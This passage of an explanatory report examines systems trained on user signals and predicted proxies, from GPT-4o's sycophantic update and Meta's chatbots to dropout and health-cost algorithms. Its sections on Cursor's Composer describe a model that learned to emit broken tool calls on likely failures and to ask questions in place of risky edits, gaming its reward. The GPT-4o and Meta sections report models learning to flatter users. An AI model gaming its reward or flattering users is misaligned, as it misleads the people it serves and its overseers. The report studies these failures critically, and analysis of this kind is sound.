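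Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a firmer diagnosis in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They write that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Yet the version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, according to a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. That version was released in March, so the reward added in April can't explain its behaviour, though other training on user feedback might.

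OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers, which it collected through ChatGPT millions of times a day, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Early versions trained this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on a public site where people vote between two anonymous models. Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

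OpenAI writes that in A/B tests before the April release, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those users were also more likely to return each day. If so, the proxy and an early reading of the business metric rose together, while the model got worse by the standard OpenAI had set for it. A longer test of return visits might have given a different result, but not necessarily, because some people may keep coming back to a chatbot that flatters them.

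Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no sycophancy test among its release checks, and it launched the model based on the A/B results. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI still had a commercial reason to train on user feedback. According to Low, training on user signals had produced a "wow" rise in daily active users on the company's internal dashboards. This is weaker evidence than the A/B results, because the dashboards were not randomised tests and ChatGPT was growing quickly for other reasons. In October 2025, after a less flattering model had replaced GPT-4o, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.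 In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals". The Journal reported that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach.

A short test of usage would not record the harms that were reported later. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and several families have sued. These cases span months and more than one version, so they can't be attributed to the April update, which was live for only a few days. OpenAI disputes how far the chatbot caused such crises.

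### Live training of a coding model

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, trains its Composer model on programmers' interactions with it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from live sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on a set of test tasks and releases it. Because the cycle is short, the model learns mostly from its own recent behaviour. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data.

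In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, while dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. These measures are closer to a programmer's goal than a thumbs-up is, since an edit that stays in the code was probably useful. But Cursor does not report sample sizes, confidence intervals, or any effect on subscriptions. Users may also have complained less because the model was faster, not because its code was better, the same difficulty Booking.com had with slow models.

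Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. One was to produce broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. A tool call is a formatted request to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward.

The policy gradient described earlier suggests how a model can learn to make broken calls without being rewarded for them. When a genuine attempt fails, training makes that attempt less likely. Because probabilities sum to 1, the alternatives become more likely, including the broken call, which training never penalizes. On tasks that usually go well, genuine attempts earn positive rewards and keep their share of the probability. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

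The other involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer could not lose points for code it had not written. It increasingly asked questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell sharply. The team noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the rate stabilised.

Behaviour like this can make a quality measure rise while the product gets worse. Suppose a model makes one edit for each of 100 requests, and 90% of its edits last on the 80 easy requests but only 50% on the 20 hard ones. In total, 82% of its edits last. If the model instead answers the hard requests with questions, it makes only 80 edits, of which 72 last. The rate rises to 90%, but programmers get 10 fewer lasting edits. A team that tracks the share of edits that last also needs to track how many edits the model makes.

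Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit than simulated training, because every step from data collection to reward calculation can have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to sustain, because real users want their work done and will react if it isn't, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Each attempted hack therefore reveals a flaw that can be fixed.

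This argument has some merit for code. A programmer soon finds out whether a program runs, and a simulated user may not react as a real one would. Cursor's own tests also give the argument some support. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that public coding benchmarks often correlate only loosely with how useful a model is in practice.

But Cursor's examples are weak evidence that users expose hacks sooner than simulations do. Monitoring revealed the falling edit rate, and the same kind of monitoring works in simulations. While training Composer 2 in simulated sessions, Cursor noticed that the model had started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal as its only tool. The team could add rewards to discourage such habits before any customer encountered them. Nobody has published a comparison of how quickly the two kinds of training reveal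 the same flaw.

The argument also holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", which is in doubt. Users will report a hack that gets in their way, but they may reward one that pleases them, as Meta's users did with cheerful goodbyes and OpenAI's test group did with flattery. OpenAI's public release did expose the problem within days, which partly supports Cursor's view, but it did so through complaints rather than through the thumbs ratings or usage figures, which had looked good.

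Feedback on Composer mostly arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect it to become rarer but clearer as coding models take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work. The reward would then be closer to the outcome but slower to arrive, much like moving from completed plays towards renewals.

### Advertisements written to attract clicks

Meta also trained a language model on a measure of commercial performance. Meta's Text Generation tool suggests variations on an advertisement that a business has written, and the business chooses which to use. The original model learned by imitating examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained to write text that gets more clicks.

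The training data came from businesses that had tried several human-written texts for the same advertisement, with the same image and target audience. Each pair of texts became one example, and the text with the higher click-through rate was labelled the winner. This avoids much of the confounding in ordinary click data, since a restaurant's advertisement is never compared with an estate agent's. The comparison is still imperfect because Meta's system favours texts that seem to be doing well and may show different texts to different people.

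The reward model trained on about seven million of these pairs picked the winner in new pairs only about 57% of the time. Noise in the clicks must be part of the reason. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, and Facebook shows each 2,000 times, the minimum for inclusion, the worse text will get more clicks 29% of the time. Even a reward model that always recognised the better text would agree with the data on such pairs only 71% of the time.

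Training on this weak reward model soon led to overoptimisation, as in the laboratory experiments. The reward score kept rising, but after a certain number of steps the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The team used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose an earlier version of the language model.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or the imitation model. Adjusted for the advertisers' characteristics, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for this gain. The unadjusted gain was 13%, so the click-through rate very probably rose, but by an uncertain amount.

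Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, without creating more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the advertisers liked the suggestions. The additional variations could also explain some of the extra clicks, because Meta's system tends to show whichever variation performs best, and the best of a larger set will usually be better even if the average text is no better.

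The study did not measure advertisers' sales. In a footnote, Jiang and colleagues say clicks are a proxy for the true goal, purchases per view, which they considered too sparse and noisy to use. If one click in 50 leads to a purchase, chance alone makes a count of purchases about seven times as noisy, relative to its size, as a count of clicks. Detecting the same percentage gain in purchases would therefore take about 50 times as many views, and the test was only just large enough to detect the gain in clicks.

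The paper nevertheless describes the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That follows only if the extra clicks are about as likely as the others to lead to a sale:

sales per view = clicks per view × sales per click

A 6.3% fall in sales per click would cancel the gain. Text that attracts clicks from people who don't intend to buy could easily cause such a fall, and neither the reward nor the test would show it.

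### What the four tests covered

| System | What training rewarded | What the randomised test measured | What went unmeasured or unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Helpfulness, safety and predicted love reactions | Love reactions | Retention |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Several signals, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Users' preferences and, reportedly, daily return visits | Sycophancy and longer-term effects |
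| Composer | Users' responses to its work | Lasting edits, dissatisfied messages, response time | Subscriptions |
| AdLlama | Predicted click-through rate | Clicks and variations created | Advertisers' sales |

In every one of these tests, users responded well by the measures the company had chosen, so training on user signals works in that sense. None of the tests has a published figure for the outcome that would matter most to the business. The closest evidence is a rise in return visits at OpenAI, which employees reported without giving a number.

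Of the companies' explanations, Meta's account of the goodbyes is the best supported, because the three versions differed only in the weight on love reactions, and "bye" became more common as the weight rose. Cursor's explanations have some support, because changing the reward stabilised the model's editing. OpenAI's explanation is a plausible reconstruction of the effects of several simultaneous changes. The claim that AdLlama improved advertisers' returns is inferred from clicks.

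### Sales and engagement in newer accounts

Some accounts from 2026 measure outcomes closer to the business metric than clicks. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests search queries on the home page of the Chinese shopping site Taobao and is trained with rewards based on clicks. In a 30-day A/B test, orders attributed to the suggestions rose by 10.3% and their sales value by 10.7%. Seven-day retention was 3.7% higher. These results suggest that a click-based reward can be compatible with higher sales. However, some of the attributed orders may have come from people who would otherwise have bought through another part of the site.

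Taobao's 30-day test, which measured sales, also compared whole systems, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the click reward. A separate ten-day test isolated the effect of daily training on live clicks, but the reported improvements were in click-through and a related measure, not in sales.

Coding tools can be judged by whether the code that users accept survives, as well as by how often they accept it. Google's *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) compares Gemini with a version fine-tuned for the company's own programmers. The programmers accepted the fine-tuned model's blocks of code 4.5% more often, and the accepted code was 16.8% more likely to survive into the final submission. The acceptance rate alone would have understated the improvement. Tests of coding tools still tend to be short, however. Most of those in *Building a Unified Inline Code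 Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) ran for one or two weeks, which is enough to cover differences between weekdays but not to measure renewals.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of repeated training and testing. It reports week-long A/B tests of eight versions of Meta's chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, released between August 2024 and April 2025. Seven of the eight versions improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth (the average share of days on which people used the chatbots) and 19.4% in depth (the amount of use among those who used them at all). The main reward came from trained annotators' choices between replies, and predictions of users' behaviour supplemented it.

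The exception, version 12, is a rare public example of overoptimisation in a live product with published figures for both the proxy and the outcome. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions, but depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. An influx of casual users probably doesn't explain the fall, because breadth rose by only 0.05%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, rated version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time, which could have served as a warning before release.

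Nie and colleagues now aim to keep this preference rate below 65%. The next three versions stayed below that threshold and engagement rose again, but a threshold based on one failure may not suit other products. The tests were also short. If users take a month to show half of their learned response, as they do with ranking changes, only about 15% of that response would appear within a week.

Reward models also became less accurate on newer data. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the reply that annotators preferred 72.5% of the time on data from that period, but only 56–58% of the time on later batches. In another A/B test, Meta trained the same starting model on prompts from either conversations with its latest version or older conversations. Users engaged 10.6% more deeply with the model trained on recent prompts, which supports Cursor's case for learning from fresh data.

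Meta's team also tried training on predicted thumbs-up and on predictions that a user would continue the conversation. In a small study, both signals mostly matched annotators' preferences between versions, but the team judged them unsuitable as direct rewards. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to a final answer and not to the clarifying question that led to it, so the reward favoured long answers over questions. Users also reacted at the end of conversations, where flattery and farewells are common. The share of positive reactions varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could score well by recognising the type of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. The team now uses these predictions only to help select example replies for the model to imitate.

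Unwanted behavior can also come from sources other than the reward. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score. The chatbot's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the training conversations, and they now clean up those conversations as well as the reward.

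## Decision systems that act on a predicted proxy

Recommenders and chatbots learn from how users respond to their output. Many organisations also use simpler systems that predict something about each person and use the prediction to decide whom to act on. A subscription service predicts who will cancel and sends those members a discount. An advertiser pays to reach likely buyers, and a school offers tutoring to pupils who seem likely to drop out.

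These systems share an error. They predict what will happen to a person, but the value of acting on someone lies in how far the action *changes* what happens. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with the action and Y(0) the outcome without it. For people with characteristics x, the average effect of acting is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) | x] − E[Y(0) | x]

A risk score estimates only the second term. That term limits the size of the effect, because a discount can't prevent more cancellations than would happen without it. If 1% of a group would cancel without the discount, offering it can retain at most one member in a hundred. A larger effect is possible when the risk is high, but the discount may still prevent few cancellations.

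### A perfect prediction that picks the wrong members

Suppose the video service is considering a retention offer. It has four equally common types of member, and their overall cancellation rate is the usual 10% a month.

| Type of member | Cancel without the offer | Cancel with the offer | Cancellations prevented per 1,000 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has stopped watching | 28% | 29% | −10 |
| Watches less than before | 8% | 4% | 40 |
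| Returns for each new series | 3% | 2% | 10 |
| Watches most days | 1% | 1% | 0 |

The service can afford 1,000 offers for every 4,000 members. If it knows each member's risk of cancelling exactly and starts with the highest, all the offers go to people who have stopped watching. The offer reminds some of them that they are still paying, which causes ten extra cancellations. Choosing members at random would prevent ten cancellations, and choosing those who respond most to the offer would prevent 40, as many as sending it to all 4,000.

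A better risk model makes this worse, because a mediocre one would send some of the offers to other types of customer by mistake, and those offers would prevent cancellations.

### Retention offers

In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used two field experiments to test the usual practice of targeting the customers most likely to leave. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award*, a membership organisation in North America added a gift to some renewal notices, and a wireless company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza then used the results to estimate how well each customer's history predicted their response to the offer.

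In Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2021), Ascarza writes that among more than 14,000 customers, the risk of leaving had little correlation with response to the offer, and the most responsive group barely overlapped with the high-risk group. At the wireless company, data usage predicted customers' response, but the time since they were last active predicted only their risk of leaving.

Targeting customers by response instead of risk of leaving reduced the share who left by between 4.1 and 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association. In some cases, targeting the riskiest customers made more of them leave. The gift, for example, helped keep members who had visited within the past year but drove away some who had not visited for a long time. Ascarza suggests that the gift reminded them how little they used their membership.

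The companies assigned the offers at random, but they did not run the two targeting rules against each other. Grewal (2019) notes in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* that the comparison comes from simulations using the field data. The random assignment still allows a fair test of any rule, provided the analyst developed the rule on other customers. The analyst can take the customers whom the rule would have chosen and compare those who got the offer with those who did not. The bigger limitation is that the evidence covers only two campaigns.

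Retention campaigns can also increase churn on average. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* describes an earlier field experiment in which a company encouraged customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of these customers left, compared with 6% of the control group. Advice to reconsider their plan may also prompt customers to check what rivals charge.

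Targeting by risk sometimes works. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* reports a randomised trial in which a telecommunications company put a random subset of likely leavers on a list to be called. Their rate of leaving fell by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%, so the company kept about one extra customer for every 53 on the list. The trial shows that the calls helped the company keep high-risk customers, but not whether the same number of calls would have kept more customers if it had chosen whom to call differently.

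Even the response to an offer is not quite what a company wants, because customers differ in value and offers cost money. The expected profit from an offer is roughly

effect on the chance of staying × value of the customer − cost of the offer

A $3.50 retention offer is profitable if it raises the chance of keeping a $100 customer by four percentage points, because the expected gain is $4. It loses money on a $30 customer even if it raises that chance by ten points, because the expected gain is only $3. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* trains the prediction model directly on this kind of profit gain, so mistakes about valuable customers count for more. In two field experiments, this approach produced significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models.

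### Reminders to renew student aid

American students must renew their federal financial aid application every year. In 2017 and 2018 the City University of New York and the behavioural design organisation ideas42 randomly chose community college students to receive extra reminders by text and email. The reminders raised the share who filed by a priority deadline from 37% to 43% in the first year and from 38% to 50% in the second.

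Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, asked which students should get the reminders if the university could send them to only half. They used the 2017 trial, which had 25,167 students and a large control group. As with the retention offers, they evaluated each targeting rule afterwards, on students they had not used to fit it.

| Half of students who get reminders | Share of the full gain |
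|---|---|
| Least likely to file without a reminder | Under a third |
| Chosen at random | Half |
| Largest effect as estimated by a causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effect according to a simple model built on the predicted chance of filing | About 75% |

Targeting the students who seemed to need help most was clearly worse than choosing students at random. Judging from the figures, reminders raised filing by about four percentage points among the half of students less likely to file, and by more than twice as much among the other half. Athey and colleagues think a reminder is too weak to persuade someone who is far from filing, but can prompt someone who is close to filing to do it. Students who had dropped out by the time the reminders went out also responded less.

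A causal forest estimates treatment effects without assuming much about their pattern. Each of its 3,000 trees repeatedly splits students by traits such as age and grades, looking for groups that responded differently, and the forest averages the results. Its estimates were noisy. The simple model first predicts each student's chance of filing without a reminder, which is fairly easy, and then assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same number.

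Suppose a reminder multiplies a student's odds of filing by 1.3. A student with a 50% chance of filing has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1.3 to 1, or 56.5%. A student at 5% rises only to 6.4%, and one at 95% only to 96.1%. Reminders therefore go first to students near 50%, who gain the most. The model has to estimate only one number about the effect of reminders, so noise does it little harm, but it would fail if the effects followed some other pattern.

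The 95% intervals for the two best rules overlap (60–77% for the causal forest and 67–84% for the simple model), so the ranking between them is less certain than their lead over the risk-based rule. Athey and colleagues also tried a hybrid that uses both the predicted chance of filing and the causal forest's estimates, and learns from the data how much weight to give each. On the real data it did about as well as the simple model or slightly worse. In simulations it was the safest choice, because it came close to the simple model when effects varied little between students and matched the causal forest, the best method in that case, when they varied a lot.

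None of the estimates suggested that reminders discouraged anyone from filing, and reminders are cheap, so a university without a tight budget should probably send them to everybody. Filing by the deadline is also a proxy for the university's goal of keeping students enrolled. Athey and colleagues cite some support for this link from an earlier study by Castleman and Page, in which text messages encouraging students to apply for aid raised retention into the second year by 14%.

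### Paying for customers who were already coming

Online advertising often involves the same mistake, because a person who clicks on an advertisement was usually already interested. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) measured how much eBay gained from the advertisements it bought on search engines.

Some of eBay's search advertisements appeared when people searched for the word "eBay". When the company stopped buying them on one search engine, almost all of those visitors still came by clicking the unpaid link to eBay on the same page. The advertisements had no measurable short-term benefit. Many of the people who clicked them did buy something, but eBay was paying for visits it would have had for free.

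For other searches, such as the name of a product, eBay switched off its advertisements in some regions of the United States and kept them running in others. The conventional method, which relates sales to advertising spending across regions and dates, had given an estimated return on investment above 4,100%, or above 1,000% after adjusting for differences between regions and dates. The estimate from the experiment was −63%, so each dollar spent brought back about 37 cents. The 95% interval ran from −124% to −3%, so the advertisements very probably lost money in the short run, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

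The two methods can give different returns for the same campaign. Suppose 1,000 clicks cost $500, and 100 of the people who click each make a purchase that earns the company $10. Crediting all the purchases to the advertisements gives $1,000, a return of 100%. If 80 of the buyers would have bought anyway, the advertisements brought in only $200, and the return is −60%.

Blake and colleagues found that advertisements did influence new and infrequent users. But most of the spending was on frequent users, whose purchases did not depend on the advertisements. An automated bidding system that learns to pay more for clicks that are followed by sales would favour these frequent users. The experiment assigned whole regions, not individuals. It also covered a very well-known company, and people may not find a little-known shop through an unpaid link.

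### Warning schools about likely dropouts

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin predicted every middle school pupil's chance of graduating on time and gave the predictions to schools. The Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income and school size, and labelled each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined DEWS predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders.

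The predictions ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of those in the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% in the moderate group and under 70% in the high-risk group. These figures don't measure whether the system helped anyone. Perdomo and colleagues say a high-risk label should be a "self-negating" prophecy. If schools had used the labels to help every high-risk pupil graduate, the labels would have looked useless as predictions.

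Wisconsin did not assign the labels at random, so the team used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. The state added a small margin to each pupil's predicted chance of graduating and labelled pupils high risk if the total was below 0.785. A pupil at 0.784 is nearly identical to one at 0.786, but only the first gets the label. A jump in graduation rates at the cut-off should therefore be an effect of the label.

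The estimated effect was a rise of 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 11.6. That would be a large benefit if it were real, about equal to the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the cut-off to be included in the estimate, and the width of the interval implies that the study could reliably have detected only effects of about ten points or more. The result also provides little evidence about pupils far below the cut-off, who are at greatest risk.

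One plausible reason for a small effect is that labeling pupils high-risk does not ensure that they get help. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what they did. Nobody can therefore tell whether the help was ineffective or never given.

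Randomised trials of other early warning systems have been similarly disappointing. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states, in which about half the schools adopted such a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial with 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial ran long enough to establish whether these systems affect graduation rates.

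Perdomo and colleagues also found that facts about a pupil's school and district predicted dropping out almost as well as the full set of data, because Wisconsin's school districts are so segregated by income and race. Within a school, test scores and other individual information were only weakly related to who graduated. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that a system based on whole schools or districts would be as reliable and "much more actionable", because the state could direct money and training to them.

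The argument that school-level targeting would raise graduation just as much depends on help working equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. The student aid trial shows that this assumption can be false, and no one has tested school-level targeting in Wisconsin. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the finding to places as different from Wisconsin as New York City. They reach the same conclusions in the version of the paper published in 2025, including that the effect on graduation may be zero.

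### Health costs as a measure of need

The Wisconsin system predicted the outcome the state cared about, but some systems predict a proxy for the outcome that matters, which adds a second source of error. The best-known case is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*.

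The program predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. Costs are easy to find in insurance records, and sick people generally cost more to treat. But Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, partly because they had less access to care. As a result, at the score that automatically put patients forward for the extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. The cost predictions were accurate for both groups, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

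Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same kind of data but changed the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. Black patients made up 14% of the top 3% of scores when the label was total cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the program's manufacturer, they also tried a label that combined cost with health. This reduced the excess illness of Black patients, compared with White patients who had the same score, by 84%.

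This study used records and was not a randomised trial, so it shows who would have been selected under each label but not whether anyone's health would have improved. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the patients who would benefit most depends on treatment effects. Health systems avoid estimating these by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme. The new label measures need much better, but the study did not test that assumption.

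### When the prediction is the better guide

Effects may be what matter to an organisation, but they are much harder to estimate than risks. A company can learn about risk from years of ordinary records, but it can learn reliably about an offer's effect only from customers in an experiment. Even then, it never sees the same customer both with and without the offer.

We can quantify this with the selection formula from the theory section. Suppose the video service divides its members into many small segments and tests an offer on 1,000 members of each, giving it to half of them. If 10% cancel, the standard error of a segment's estimated effect is 1.9 percentage points. If the true effects differ between segments by a standard deviation of one point, most of the variation in the estimates is noise, and their correlation with the true effects is only 0.47. A precisely measured risk score would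 be a better guide if its correlation with the true effects were 0.6. With 10,000 members per segment, the correlation of the estimated effects rises to 0.86, which makes them clearly better than the risk score.

Fernández-Loría and Provost argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) that a company needs only to rank its options correctly to choose well. An estimate that doubles every effect is badly wrong but still puts the same members first. A predicted proxy can be even further from the true effect and still give a useful ranking, as long as it rises and falls with the effect. Athey and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by the same two researchers, which showed that targeting by predicted outcomes can beat targeting by estimated effects when the effect estimates are noisy.

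The student aid trial partly supports them. When the budget covered a large share of students, starting with those most likely to file did better than the causal forest. The worst rule in the trial used the same prediction but started with the students least likely to file. Both rules had seemed plausible beforehand, and no one could have told from records of past filing which was right. Fernández-Loría and Provost do not suggest that companies should give up randomised experiments.

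Learning the direction takes less data than estimating an effect for every kind of person, but it still takes a fair amount. If reminders raise filing by five percentage points more in one half of the students than in the other, a trial needs about 12,000 students for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but only about 1,900 to detect the average effect. A pilot large enough to detect an action's average effect will therefore often be too small to show whom it works for.

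## How to find out why the business metric did not move

When a proxy reward rises but the business metric does not, a team can trace the causal chain from the training data to the renewal and look for where the gain disappears. The early checks take hours or days and the later ones can take months, so it makes sense to do them in order.

Suppose the video service picks the best of 100 new versions of its ranking model. On stored data, the chosen version's predicted reward is 15% higher than the old model's. In an A/B test with 700,000 members per group, completed plays rise by 4%. The renewal rate rises by 0.01 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.09 to +0.11.

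### Did the reward rise on fresh data?

The 15% gain means little if it comes from data the team used to train the model or to choose the winner. The team should score both models on plays logged after both steps. If the gain disappears, the model has memorised its training examples or the winning version won by chance. The team then needs more data or less training, and it has learned nothing yet about the proxy. If the gain holds up, the training did improve the proxy reward.

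This comparison doesn't work if the two models were trained on different rewards. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system at YouTube in which language models propose and test changes to the recommender. They point out that a model trained on clicks alone will have a lower prediction error than one trained on clicks and satisfaction, because clicks are easier to predict. They therefore compare reward definitions on a common measure, such as how well the model's predictions correlate with long watches.

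### Did the proxy rise for real members?

Completed plays rose by 4%, far less than the predicted 15%. This may be partly because the model favours titles with the highest predicted rewards, which include those it overrates. A test this large measures the rise to within about 0.3 percentage points, so any forecast for renewals should start from the 4%. If plays had not risen at all, the test could not have shown whether more plays lead to more renewals, and the team would have looked for prediction errors, slower pages, or a change that few members saw.

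The team should also count plays across the whole app, because a gain on one page may not raise the total. In one of the YouTube tests, a change to the model's architecture raised a metric by 0.12% on the page the model controlled, but the YouTube-wide metric changed by −0.02%, with an interval from −0.05% to +0.01%.

If offline gains often fail to carry over to the business metric, the team may need a different offline measure. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) used a single model to serve several test groups at the German retailer OTTO, each with different offline scores. This let them see which offline metrics moved with clicks, purchases after a click and units sold.

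A confirmed gain in a live test may still be a gain in a proxy rather than in the business metric. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a video service that uses a language model to check the quality of the explanations it shows with recommendations. Its team calls good offline scores necessary but not sufficient. In a five-week test on tens of millions of members, the explanations raised the number of sessions with a successful play by 0.3%. That number is still a proxy, and the result does not show whether more members renewed their subscriptions.

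### Could the test have detected the predicted gain?

The theory section gave the expected gain from the best of 100 versions for several effect-level correlations. With 700,000 members per group, the estimated effect on renewals has a standard error of 0.051 points, so the team can compare each prediction with the result:

| Effect-level correlation | Predicted gain | Chance of a significant rise | Gap between prediction and result |
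|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 points | 98% | 3.7 standard errors |
| 0.1 | 0.025 points | 7% | 0.3 standard errors |
| 0 | None | 2.5% | 0.2 standard errors |

The test was easily large enough to detect a gain of 0.2 points, and the whole interval lies below that figure, which is evidence against a strong link. It does not quite rule one out, because with a correlation of 0.8 the winning version's true effect would average 0.2 points but vary with a standard deviation of 0.06. Allowing for this variation, the result is about 13 times as likely if the correlation is 0.1 as if it is 0.8.

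The result is almost equally likely whether the correlation is 0 or 0.1. The team therefore can't tell whether completed plays are a weak proxy or a useless one, and the service has too few members to find out this way.

If the test had been smaller, with 50,000 members per group, the interval would have extended 0.37 points on either side of the estimate and included 0.2. In that case, the team should have run a larger test before blaming the proxy.

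Agreement between a prediction and a noisy result is also weak evidence that the proxy works. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) simulated tests in which the surrogate was known for all users but the final outcome was known for only a fifth of them. One method predicted the treatment effect from the surrogate alone, and another used the known outcomes to correct the predictions. A large difference between the two estimates served as a warning that the surrogate had failed.

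In one set of simulations with 10,000 users, a fifth of the treatment's effect bypassed the surrogate. The surrogate method's 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 68% of runs, yet the check raised a warning in 14%. With 100,000 users, the check could detect smaller failures, but the intervals were also narrower, so smaller failures were enough to make them miss the true effect. In a real email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the surrogate method's estimate was off by about 25%, and the check detected the error in 11% of random splits of the data. Chen recommends treating a failed check as a warning, but not treating a passed check as proof that the surrogate is valid.

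### Did any group or later period show a fall?

The average change can be near zero even when one group of members is worse off. Suppose selective viewers make up 20% of members, and their renewal rate falls by 0.3 percentage points while everyone else's rises by 0.09, so the average change is about +0.01. With 140,000 selective viewers in each test group, the confidence interval for their change runs from −0.52 to −0.08, which is good evidence of harm if the team planned before the test to look at these viewers. The next step is to change the reward for them and test again, as Pinterest did with its penalty for abandoned pins.

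If the team searches 20 separate groups of users, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant fall in the business metric even when the model affects nobody. It should therefore confirm any surprising fall in a new test.

Amudala automates part of this search by flagging groups in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction from the long-term outcome for all users. In simulated tests, this rule flagged 68% of the group results on video data and 13% on advertising data. However, a score that penalised such disagreements chose the same proxies as correlation alone. The rule also flags a group in which plays and renewals both fall while renewals rise across all users, even though the proxy correctly signals the fall in that group's renewals. Comparing plays and renewals within the same group is better for diagnosis.

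The video service should also check whether the effect changes over time. Most experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop considered novelty effects common, and one platform discards the first few days of data for this reason. But the experts disagreed about how often novelty changes a decision. A badging feature at Pinterest raised daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. If an early gain in renewals turns into a loss, the service should suspect that members have learned to expect less from the recommendations, and keep the test running before a full launch.

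The team also needs to check who has reached a renewal date. Members who joined the test first usually renew first, and the model may affect those who joined later differently. When Chen simulated such a difference, estimates from the first fifth of users were about a third too low. Short tests also miss people who rarely open the app. If the effect differs between early and late joiners, the team should wait for the later renewals.

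If the service finds no such pattern, the most likely explanation is that raising completed plays above their current level has little or no effect on renewals. Training harder on the same reward is then a poor use of the next few months.

### Blending the proxy with the business metric

The service still has to decide whether to launch the version it tested. Chou proposes basing such decisions on a weighted average of both estimates:

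blended effect = a × estimated effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × estimated effect on the business metric

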